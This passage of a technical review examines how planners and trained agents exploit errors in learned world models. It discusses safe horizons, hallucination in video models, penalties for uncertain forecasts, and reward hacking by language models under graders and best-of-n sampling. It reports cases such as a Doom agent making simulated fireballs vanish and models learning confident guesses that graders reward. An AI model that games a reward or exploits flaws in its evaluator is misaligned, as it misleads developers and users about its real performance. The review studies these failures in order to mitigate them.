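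The proof depends on how small changes to a policy's probabilities affect its real value and its value in the model. At any policy, one direction of change raises the real value fastest and one raises the model's value fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises the real value and lowers the model's value, and the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, they agree everywhere, because each value is a ratio of polynomials in the probabilities, and the directions for two such functions can't match in one region and differ in another. In that case, the model ranks all policies correctly.

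Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that reversals occur even among policies arbitrarily close to the best one, and among nearly deterministic policies, so they are not limited to poor policies that no planner would consider.

The result is weaker for a finite list, such as ten fixed dosing plans. If the real values on the list all differ, the simulation lemma guarantees the right order once its limit on the error in each value falls below half the smallest difference. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general condition under which a model can rank a finite list differently from reality without reversing any pair. Such a model might, for example, treat two unequal policies as equal. Their counterexample is harmless, because it is a task with three policies that every possible model ranks correctly.

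### The safe horizon

Because exact agreement is too much to ask, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A reversal now counts only if π beats π′ by more than ε in reality and π′ beats π by more than ε in the model. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/p)] / 2.

The formula follows from the improved simulation lemma. If both differences exceed ε, the model's value estimate for at least one of the two policies must be off by more than ε, which the lemma rules out up to the horizon H.

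For a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√p. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. A horizon ten times as long requires an error about a hundred times smaller. If each step is six hours, the two horizons are just under three days and about 25 days, and the tolerance corresponds to one six-hour period outside the normal range.

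A two-state example in the paper shows that any longer horizon is unsafe for at least one model with the same error. In a medical version of the example, drug A is harmless, while each dose of drug B has a 1 per cent chance of causing a permanent complication that ends all further reward. A model that confuses the two drugs has an error of only 0.01. At an effective horizon of 11, always giving A has a real value of 11 and always giving B has a real value of 10, but the model swaps these values, so a planner that relies on the model chooses B. At a horizon of 101, the real values are 101 and 50.5, so the same mistake loses half of the achievable value.

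Average accuracy is therefore a poor test of a model used for planning. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) notes that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and fail at one crucial transition, which a policy then learns to visit repeatedly. The paper proposes training the model against an opponent that looks for the policy with the largest gap between V and V̂. In its experiments, this cut prediction error in the regions that matter for control by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But measuring the gap requires real outcomes, and a hospital can't give patients doses chosen to expose a model's mistakes.

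A simpler defence is to plan less far ahead. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), describes an earlier result by Jiang and colleagues that fewer policies can come out as the best when the horizon is shorter, which gives the search fewer chances to find one that the model overrates. In Jiang's experiments, intermediate horizons worked best, and the best horizon grew as the model became more accurate. However, the planner ignores any harm that occurs beyond its horizon.

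### What the theorem leaves open

The exploitation theorem proves that a reversed pair exists. It does not prove that a planner will pick the wrong member of the pair, or that the difference is large enough to matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared four imperfect models of a three-state system at an effective horizon of 10, using only policies with the same action probabilities in every state.

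| Model error p | Largest actual reversal | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | none | 5.58 |
| 0.40 | none | 7.83 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The model with an error of 0.40 gives every policy the same value, so it cannot reverse the order of any two policies. The model with the largest error produces a much smaller reversal than the model with an error of 0.64, so the size of the error alone predicts the harm poorly. A planner that plans beyond the safe horizon loses the guarantee but may still do well.

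Even within the safe horizon, a planner can also choose a policy that is worse in reality than the alternative. At tolerance 1, Lobel and Parr's argument guarantees only that the loss is no more than 2. If a policy is slightly better in the model but 1.9 worse in reality, a planner would choose it, and this doesn't count as a reversal at that tolerance.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and a planner with access to the true state. Neither assumption holds for a patient, whose potassium level varies continuously and whose true state is partly hidden. The theorem also depends on p, the worst error over all states and actions, which no one can determine from any set of records. The same is true of e in the compounding-error bound.

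For deterministic models, p is almost useless. If the real process is also deterministic, any prediction that isn't exactly right counts as completely wrong, even a forecast of 3.41 instead of 3.40. A single such error anywhere raises p to 1, which reduces the safe horizon at tolerance 1 to two steps.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how far off a prediction is. Its bound on the error in a policy's value uses the stretch factor L again, together with a factor K for how strongly the policy's action changes with the state. K is included because an error in the predicted state also leads to a wrong simulated dose. The bound holds only if γL(1 + K) is below 1. With L = 0.9 and K = 0.5, this allows an effective horizon of less than four steps, even though errors would fade under a fixed sequence of doses. The bound held in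 all 525 test cases but was typically far too pessimistic, by a median factor of 29 in one set of tests and 286 in the other. In the worst cases, the actual error almost reached the bound.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another version of the simulation lemma, which replaces the worst error with the average error on the recorded data. Developers can estimate this average, but this version also adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data. A planner that stays close to what doctors already do keeps this term small but has little room to improve on them.

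### Exploitation and reward hacking

The closest counterpart to exploitation in language models is reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. For example, a language model may learn to write confident answers because the program grading it gives them high marks. Reward hacking involves a wrong goal, whereas a planner that exploits its model has the right goal but wrongly predicts the consequences of its actions.

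Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that every case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. In exploitation, the model wrongly ranks a policy π′ above a policy π that is better in reality. The proof keeps the real dynamics and constructs a reward for each state-action pair, proportional to how much more often π′ visits it than π does. Under this reward π′ scores higher, although π is better by the true reward. This formal link gives developers no new way to detect exploitation, because the construction works for any two policies with different real values and requires knowing the real dynamics.

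The reverse does not hold. Suppose the true reward is given for pressing one button and the stand-in reward for pressing another, regardless of what happens afterwards. An agent that optimises the stand-in will press the wrong button. No error about consequences could cause this mistake, because neither reward depends on them.

Plain text generation is close to this case. The next state is the text so far plus one token, so it can be computed exactly, but the grader's judgement can be wrong. When a language model acts through tools, such as a hospital's ordering system, it can also mispredict the consequences of its actions.

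### Where optimisation acts on a language model

Developers train language models against graders, and tests that reward guessing are one source of pressure towards false answers. Timor and colleagues prove that random grader errors averaging zero do not bias a standard training method, and that their effect shrinks as the number of scored attempts grows. A consistent bias, such as higher scores for confident wording, remains however many attempts the developer scores.

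Optimisation can also happen while a model is in use. In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n answers, a second model scores them and the user sees only the top one. This works like the ten-plan example, with answers instead of doses. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions on the scores, the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although it allows quality to rise throughout.

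In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured a rise and fall in the accuracy of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent when the program chose from 512 answers. On the harder reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. Yu and colleagues then borrowed a remedy from planning, lowering the scores of answers that looked atypical. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 answers was 81.1 per cent, and on BigBench-Hard it was 11.0 per cent.

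Ordinary confabulation happens without such a search. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Nobody had picked these answers from a larger batch for their high scores. DeepSeek-V3's training with graders may have made it more likely to guess, but the lower bound on false answers in the previous section applies even before such training.

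A dynamics model can also be wrong without any search, as in the forecast for the patient with failing kidneys. But planning, which LeCun recommends world models for, adds a search, and with it more risk of error. A hospital can limit this added risk by having doctors propose a few plans and using the model only to check them. Turning off best-of-n sampling, which is also a search, would not give a language model the councillor's birthday. Comparing several answers can even help if the program looks for agreement instead of a high score, as in the safeguard that abstains when two answers differ.

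## Simulator experiments on long and unfamiliar rollouts

The bounds in the last two sections depend on worst-case errors, which researchers cannot determine from records alone. A simulator, a program that computes each next state from fixed rules, partly solves this problem because it can compute the true outcome of any sequence of actions. Researchers can give the same actions to the simulator and the learned model, score the model's rollout at every step, and then repeat the test from the same starting state with a different action. However, the results may not carry over to a hospital ward, which is usually more complex and noisier than the simulated world.

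### Stable and unstable systems

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained small neural networks on an artificial system with three state variables. A number ρ determined how strongly a disturbance persisted from one step to the next, much like the stretch factor L in the compounding-error bound. When ρ was well below 1, rollout error levelled off after a short time. As ρ approached 1, accuracy worsened quickly, and above 1 the error grew too fast to plot.

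Changing the network's depth, its layer size or the amount of training data had comparatively little effect. On three simulated robots (a pole balanced on a cart, a reaching arm and a small drone), the type of model mattered more, but the ranking of the types changed from robot to robot. Anyone who claims that one type of dynamics model is reliable therefore needs to say for which system. Random noise in the system raised the error without making rollouts diverge faster.

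There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. In most cases the error levelled off only after the forecasts had become useless for control. In the artificial system, the effect of an action also changed at random from one trajectory to the next, so no model could learn it. When Lambert and colleagues removed the actions, the error fell about a hundredfold. The models may have differed so little partly because much of the error was unavoidable for all of them.

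### Three failures in 210 tasks

Lambert's networks worked with short lists of numbers, but many newer world models take in and produce images. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied how such a model fails. They assembled 65,600 recordings, or 427 hours of video, from 210 simulated tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, mazes and Atari games. Each recording includes the actions taken. They trained a model with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 200 of the tasks and left out the other ten.

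The model works in three stages. An encoder compresses each image into a code, a dynamics stage predicts the next code from the earlier codes and the action, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for a rollout that looks plausible but departs from what the simulator does. They found three forms of it:

- **The model misreads the scene.** Shown a maze with an unfamiliar layout, it may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. The rollout then starts from the wrong maze.
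- **The model ignores the action.** The forecast looks reasonable but is nearly the same whatever the action. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among recordings and count the action as ignored if the one-step error rises by less than 10 per cent.
- **The rollout diverges.** Something physically impossible happens, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point. The test for divergence is whether the rollout is no closer to the truth than a frozen copy of the last frame.

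A model that ignores actions is especially harmful in planning. A program that uses such a model to compare ten doses gets nearly the same forecast for all of them, so its choice depends on small, meaningless differences.

### Warning signals

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that a program can compute while the model runs, without knowing the true outcome. The first measures how much a predicted code changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. A large change suggests that the prediction matches no image the model can represent properly. The model generates each code by removing noise in several small steps, and the second signal measures how much its estimate of the finished code still changes during the later steps. The third measures the spread of predictions made from different random noise, with the same past and the same action.

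All three signals rise with the amount of motion in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by it. On about 9,000 new sequences from the 200 training tasks, each adjusted signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, so rollouts with higher signals tended to be worse. The sequences were 24 frames long, or 1.6 seconds of video, so this result covers only short rollouts.

Hansen and Wang also measured how well each signal separates failures from successes. Each number below is the probability that the signal ranks a random failure and a random success in the right order. Guessing would give 0.50.

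| Signal | Ignored action | Diverging rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Difference after re-encoding | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Movement between noise-removal steps | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Spread between repeated predictions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Motion in the scene alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The signals add useful information about ignored actions, but motion alone predicts divergence about as well as they do, and slightly better than the re-encoding signal. This may be because divergence is defined by comparison with a frozen frame, which is hard to beat when little moves, and dividing by motion raises the signals in those same scenes. The same effect could explain part of the 0.80 correlation.

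In principle, the re-encoding test could also miss a misread scene, because decoding and re-encoding may leave a clean image of the wrong maze unchanged. But the test's signal was on average about three times as high on the ten unfamiliar tasks as on ten familiar ones, so it did respond to unfamiliar scenes.

### Ten unfamiliar tasks

Hansen and Wang report image quality in decibels (dB), calculated as −10 log₁₀ m, where m is the mean squared error of the pixels on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each extra 10 dB divides the squared error by ten. At 38 dB a typical pixel is off by about 1 per cent of the brightness range, and at 17 dB by about 14 per cent.

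Before predicting anything, the model reconstructed images at about 38 dB on ten familiar tasks and about 17 dB on ten it had never encountered. Its rollouts were 4.2 dB better than a frozen frame on the familiar tasks and 12.5 dB worse on the unfamiliar ones, where their squared error was about 18 times that of the frozen frame.

Hansen and Wang then collected 50 new trajectories per task in several ways and trained the model further on each set. The last column in the table gives the score, between 0 and 1, of a planner that used the model to choose actions. Random actions scored 0.12.

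| New data for the unfamiliar tasks | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout compared with frozen frame (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| No actions taken | 34.7 | +0.7 | 0.16 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen to raise the re-encoding signal | 36.1 | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Human players | 37.1 | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All sources combined | 37.9 | +4.0 | 0.39 |

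Retraining on fifty trajectories repaired most of the damage to the images. Much of that damage came from the encoder and decoder. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics stage on the random-action data, rollouts were still 11.3 dB worse than a frozen frame. When they also retrained the encoder and decoder, rollouts were 2.7 dB better than a frozen frame.

Better images did not lead to better planning. With no new data, the planner scored 0.28 even though the images were badly wrong. Training on random actions made the images far better but lowered the planning score to 0.23. Both scores are rough because they come from three attempts per task. The planner also started its search from actions suggested by a network that imitates recorded actions, so part of its success may not have come from the model's forecasts. Even so, good-looking video is weak evidence that a model is useful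 for choosing actions.

### Whether data coverage explains the failures

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is "inherently a data coverage issue", meaning it arises where training data are sparse. The repair with 50 trajectories supports this, as does their comparison with encoders and decoders that other developers had trained on much larger image collections. The best of these reconstructed the unfamiliar tasks at 36.6 dB without further training. Rao and colleagues found a similar pattern with SkyJEPA, the drone model described earlier. Its prediction error fell from 5.4 to 1.4 as the training data grew from 1,000 to 1.5 million samples and covered more kinds of flight. Because the amount and variety of data rose together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

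Other results fit the claim less well. The number of training frames per task, a crude measure of coverage, predicted divergence hardly better than guessing. Hansen and Wang also drew training examples equally from all tasks, so that tasks with short recordings counted as much as Atari games. This improved rollouts on the 200 training tasks by 0.9 dB but did not improve those on the unfamiliar tasks.

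The experiment used one architecture at one size, so it can't rule out that a different design would need less coverage. Hansen and Wang say it remains open whether the findings carry over to models with billions of parameters, or to real robots with noisy sensors and a partly hidden state. Their remedy also requires collecting the missing data. In a simulator that takes computing time, but the missing data on potassium doses in kidney failure would have to come from patients.

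### Learning a law or copying cases

A model that had learned a system's underlying law would need less training coverage, because the law also holds outside the training range. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used a two-dimensional simulator to test whether video models had learned such laws. In the simplest task, a ball moves at constant speed. The model receives three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest of a 32-frame video. A program measures the ball's speed in the generated video and compares it with the true speed.

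A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range and 0.427 outside it. The measuring program alone has an error of 0.010, so the result within the range is nearly perfect. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a smaller model, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better than the one with 310 million.

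Kang and colleagues traced some errors to models imitating similar training examples. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction mid-flight, as if it had switched to the nearest fast example. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model could turn a red square into a ball, which suggests it matched examples by colour before shape. Kang and colleagues note that researchers have seen similar case-based behaviour in language models.

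The models did better with new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight object types, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten for testing. Human judges found 67 per cent of the test videos physically implausible when the training data covered 6 combinations, and 10 per cent when it covered 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the gain may come partly from the extra data.

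Later work confirms some of these limits and finds others less strict. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested a video model that takes actions as input. The model remained accurate when cubes were pushed to unfamiliar positions or there were more cubes than in training, but it became less accurate with cloth, particles and robots with many joints. In *Apple-π* (2026), video models generally did worse when a scene combined several physical laws than when it involved gravity, momentum or inertia alone. They also did worse on real footage than on simulated scenes governed by the same laws, so simulator scores may overstate how well a model predicts real scenes.

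*ViDecide* (2026) gives the strongest evidence that some models can generalise beyond their training range. It trained video models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with up to three boxes, and on FlowFree, a dot-connecting puzzle, with boards of up to 8 × 8 squares. It then tested them on Sokoban with four and five boxes and on FlowFree with 9 × 9 boards. Models that generate the whole video at once solved almost none of these puzzles. Models that generate one frame after another solved between 32 and 51 per cent, and further training on their own videos raised this to between 38 and 74 per cent.

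Kang's models also processed the whole video at once, so their design may have contributed to their failure. But a larger Sokoban puzzle consists of the same moves as a smaller one, so it is more like a new combination than a speed outside the training range.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also forecast accurately without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions of the next position accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation, and it also generated long orbits accurately.

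Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. If the model had represented orbits in these terms, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the force well, but its predictions were poor. They also searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five separate samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, three of which did not include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

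Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such a model instead learns only as much of the state as its training task requires. Models trained to predict moves usually proposed legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues then trained one to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the real board.

This makes no difference to someone who only wants the next position in a similar solar system. But it matters for other questions, such as how firing a rocket will alter an orbit. Answering that requires knowing the forces, and accurate past forecasts give no assurance that the model has them right.

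Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure depends on how developers build the model. Vafa's transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit broke up into four clouds of points. A model cannot recover a law that depends on distance if it doesn't represent distances reliably.

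Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. Rounding to a bin can correct small mistakes, so rollouts without bins were more prone to accumulating error. To make the model more robust, the researchers added noise to its training inputs. The new model fitted an ellipse to each orbit, as Kepler had done. It represented Newton's forces only when the researchers also limited its input to the most recent positions. In Newtonian mechanics, two recent positions a short time apart are enough to determine the next one. Nobody knows how many past blood tests would be enough to determine a patient's next potassium level. The experiments also used an idealised case with one planet and a fixed sun.

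### Prediction in an abstract representation

Supporters of JEPA can object that failures of video generators are weak evidence about JEPA models, which do not have to reproduce texture and lighting. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, LeCun holds that prediction in an abstract representation is sufficient and that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity. The Shanghai team replies that only testing can show how much reconstruction matters.

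The objection that models waste capacity on visual detail has some force against Kang's experiments, where colour took priority over shape, but less against the others. Lambert's networks predicted physical quantities and Vafa's transformer predicted coordinates, so neither had visual detail to predict. Hansen and Wang's dynamics stage already predicts compressed codes, although its encoder learned them by reconstructing images. A JEPA encoder could also encode an unfamiliar maze incorrectly, and without a decoder nobody would see that the walls were wrong.

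Rao and colleagues measured error growth in SkyJEPA by dividing the error of a rollout by the error the same model makes when it receives the true past states at every step. The ratio is 1 if feeding predictions back adds no error. After 60 steps, or three seconds of flight, it was about 1.4 for SkyJEPA and 2.4 for a model that predicts the next physical state directly, so SkyJEPA's errors still compounded, but more slowly. SkyJEPA had the higher ratio during roughly the first ten steps, when both models' errors were small.

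A comparison of several versions of the model indicates where the accuracy comes from:

| Model | Position error | Orientation error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction of the physical state | 8.80 m | 53.4° |
| Representation learned by reconstruction, ordinary decoder | 6.82 m | 45.2° |
| JEPA, ordinary decoder | 5.56 m | 40.2° |
| Representation learned by reconstruction, physics-based decoder | 1.53 m | 5.3° |
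| JEPA, physics-based decoder | 1.43 m | 4.7° |

The physics-based decoder calculates the drone's movement from known equations and uses a neural network only for corrections. It reduced JEPA's position error by about three quarters. With this decoder, using JEPA instead of reconstruction reduced the error by only another 7 per cent. Rao and colleagues did not give the direct predictor the same equations, so the difference between the first and last rows combines the effects of the representation and the physics.

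SkyJEPA also can't test the main argument for JEPA, because its inputs are positions, speeds and orientations, which contain no irrelevant visual detail to leave out. V-JEPA 2, a JEPA model that learns from video, is closer to what LeCun has in mind. Rao and colleagues cite it as an example of progress in video prediction but do not compare its rollout errors with SkyJEPA's. They write that earlier JEPA work in robotics mostly dealt with high-level planning, and that several of the models had run only on toy problems or in simulation.

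In outdoor flights, SkyJEPA controlled a real drone after training only in simulation. On a circular course, its average position error was 0.24 metres, compared with 0.39 for the direct predictor. With a 300-gram load on a slower circle, the errors were 0.46 and 0.62 metres. The load added about 23 per cent to the drone's 1.3 kilograms, and the training simulations had varied its mass by up to 50 per cent. The total weight was therefore within the training range, although Rao and colleagues present the load as a change that the training data did not cover. The controller planned only 0.75 seconds ahead and repeatedly restarted its forecasts from new measurements. The flights therefore show that short, frequently corrected forecasts can work on a real drone, but they do not test long rollouts.

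Built-in structure also helped in *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025), which describes a model that represents a scene explicitly in three dimensions. When the researchers removed the ground, which never happened in the training data, the model's rollouts remained physically consistent. A video model with additional training on the same kind of scene often left the objects hanging in the air. When the researchers added more objects, the video model merged them before they touched, while the three-dimensional model kept them separate. These are individual examples, so they don't provide an error rate for either model.

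## Experiments in which an agent is trained inside the learned model

In most of the rollout experiments above, the actions came from recordings or from researchers, so nothing steered the model towards its mistakes. An agent trained inside the model can learn to seek out those mistakes when they raise its score, which is called model exploitation. To measure the effect, researchers run the trained policy in both the learned model and the real environment and compare the scores. The "real environment" is usually a video game or a simulated robot.

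### Fireballs in a learned game

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned copy of a scene from the shooting game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player moves left or right to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The game counts as solved when the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

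The data were 10,000 games played with random moves. One network learned to compress each image into a code of 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next code and whether the player would die. A controller with only 1,088 parameters chose the moves. A program trained it only in the learned game, trying out 64 variants at a time and deriving new ones from those that survived longest.

In early trials, the controller moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball began to form, certain movements made it disappear. These tricks do not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the tricks were easier to find because the controller's input included the predicting network's internal memory, as if a player could read the game engine's variables.

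The second network outputs a probability distribution over the next code, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the program draws from it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures. The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
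| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The two controllers with almost perfect imagined scores did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller did not need a trick to score well inside the model. The network represents "the monster fires" and "the monster holds its fire" as separate possible outcomes, and with so little randomness it never switched to the first. The monsters held their fire whatever the controller did, so learning to dodge could not improve its score.

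At higher temperatures the fireballs return and fly less predictably, so a trick that depends on one particular error often fails, while dodging still works. At a temperature of 1.30, the noise made the learned game so hard that the controller learned less.

This result is a reason for caution about Nabla's promise of determinism, because the most nearly deterministic version of this model had the largest gap between imagined and real scores. Ha and Schmidhuber also could not have identified 1.15 as the best setting from the imagined scores; they had to test in the real game.

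### Short rollouts from real states

A policy has less chance to exploit errors if each rollout stops before they grow. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, built a method called model-based policy optimisation (MBPO) on this idea. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the states it visits.
2. An ensemble, meaning several separately trained models, learns from the stored data.
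3. A program picks stored states at random and runs a rollout of k steps from each, using a randomly chosen member of the ensemble for each prediction.
4. The policy trains on these short rollouts and returns to the real environment.

On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the score that a leading model-free method reached after 3 million.

The best value of k depends on two quantities. Let c be the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data, and m the model's error under the new policy. With a maximum reward of R and an effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), the bound that Janner and colleagues prove simplifies to

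real value ≥ value from k-step rollouts − 2R(h²γᵏc + hkm).

The term with c shrinks as k grows, because more of the experience comes from the new policy. The term with m grows, because the model has more steps in which to make errors. An extra step improves the bound as long as γᵏc is larger than m. With γ = 0.9, c = 0.10 and m = 0.05, the best length is seven steps. If m is larger than c, the best length is zero, which means the agent should not use the model.

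Without any assumption about how accurate the model remains under a new policy, the worst-case estimate of m is always larger than c, so the theory alone never justifies using the model. Janner and colleagues justified its use by measuring how fast the model's error grew as the policy changed. The error grew more slowly for models trained on more data.

Short rollouts also worked better in their experiments. On a simulated hopping robot, the best results came from lengthening the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. At 200 steps, the model was still accurate enough to learn from, but the resulting policies were worse. With short rollouts, imagined and real returns were highly correlated on this task, and imagined returns tended to be too low across all tasks. Exploitation of the model would have made them too high.

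*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) refines MBPO by adapting the rollouts to where the model seems reliable. Both methods collect new data from the real environment, which can reveal a bad policy and correct the model in the next round. With a dosing policy, that correction would come only after patients had received the wrong dose.

### Penalties for uncertain forecasts

In offline training, the agent learns only from existing records and collects no new data. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted MBPO to this case by subtracting a penalty from each predicted reward:

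penalised reward = r − λu,

where r is the predicted reward, u an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ the weight of the penalty. Suppose the model forecasts 15 hours in the normal potassium range for an unusual dosing plan, with a total uncertainty of 3, and 12 hours for the standard plan, with an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 2 the plans score 9 and 11, so the planner keeps the standard one.

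If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised value is no higher than its real value. The true error is unknown, so MOPO estimates it from an ensemble of models. Each model predicts an average and a spread for the next state, and u is the largest of these spreads. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in such methods as disagreement between the models, which is different from the spread of outcomes a single model predicts. A model can predict a wide spread because the outcome is random, while disagreement suggests a lack of data. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties and found that those based on the whole ensemble tracked model error best.

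In one test, the agent learned from recordings of a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead, but was rewarded for running at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded run scored 2,312 by this measure. MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 14, and MOPO scored 2,531. MOPO had a higher average score than MBPO on eleven of twelve standard sets of recordings, although results varied widely between training runs. On the twelfth, from a hopping robot, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24.

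### Stopping at unfamiliar states

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) used a stricter rule. They trained four models on the same records, and if any two predictions differed by more than a set threshold at any step, the rollout moved to a halt state that the agent could not leave and where it received a large negative reward. For a patient with failing kidneys, four models might predict potassium levels of 4.1, 4.6, 5.9 and 6.3 after the same dose. A planner using this rule would avoid that dose, even if the average forecast looked good.

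Without the halting rule, policies for three of four simulated robots improved at first but could deteriorate quickly after a few hundred training updates. With it, they improved almost steadily, and their imagined value never rose far above their real value. On the twelve sets of recordings used to test MOPO, MOReL scored 64 on average and MOPO scored 37. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a version of the halting rule.

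The rule cannot make up for missing data. MOReL's four-legged robot scored 3,663 when the recordings came from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 when they came from random movement. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can come close to the best policy if that policy depends on situations absent from the data. A hospital that adopts such a rule therefore gets a cautious planner that is of little help to the patients least represented in the hospital's records.

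### A perfect model that made agents worse

MOPO and MOReL both assume that agents trained inside a learned model fail because of errors in the model. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Performance collapsed on most tasks, when it should have improved if the assumption were correct. In the table, a score of about 100 is expert level. MOBILE is a more recent method that uses penalties, and RAVL is the remedy the paper proposes.

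| Simulated robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopping | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walking | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

This happens because the rollouts are short. These agents learn an estimate of the value of each state. After every simulated step, the program sets the estimate for the current state to the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose rollouts last five steps and the agent can reach a certain state only on the fifth. The program uses that state's estimate to update the estimate for the state before it, but no rollout continues from that state, so the program never corrects its estimate. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to head for that state, and the error spreads back to the estimates for all the states on the way.

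On the walking task, wrong rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the inflated value estimates, but the rewards stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional test, correcting the value estimates at 0.4 per cent of states solved the problem. RAVL trains several value estimates and uses the lowest, which reduces overestimates at states where the estimates differ.

The older penalties seem to have worked partly by accident. States that agents reach only at the end of a rollout tend to lie far from the recorded data, where the models are uncertain, so the penalty discouraged the agent from going there. With the true dynamics there is no uncertainty, so there is no penalty. The 2021 comparison of penalties had already found that the hopping and walking tasks sometimes needed much longer rollouts than MOPO used. This fits the explanation, since longer rollouts should leave fewer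 states that the agent can reach only at the end.

A gap between imagined and real scores is therefore not always caused by errors in the dynamics model. Sims and colleagues caution that the learned models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, and that both problems may occur together elsewhere. Their finding does not explain the failures in Doom, where training used each game's total score, not value estimates.

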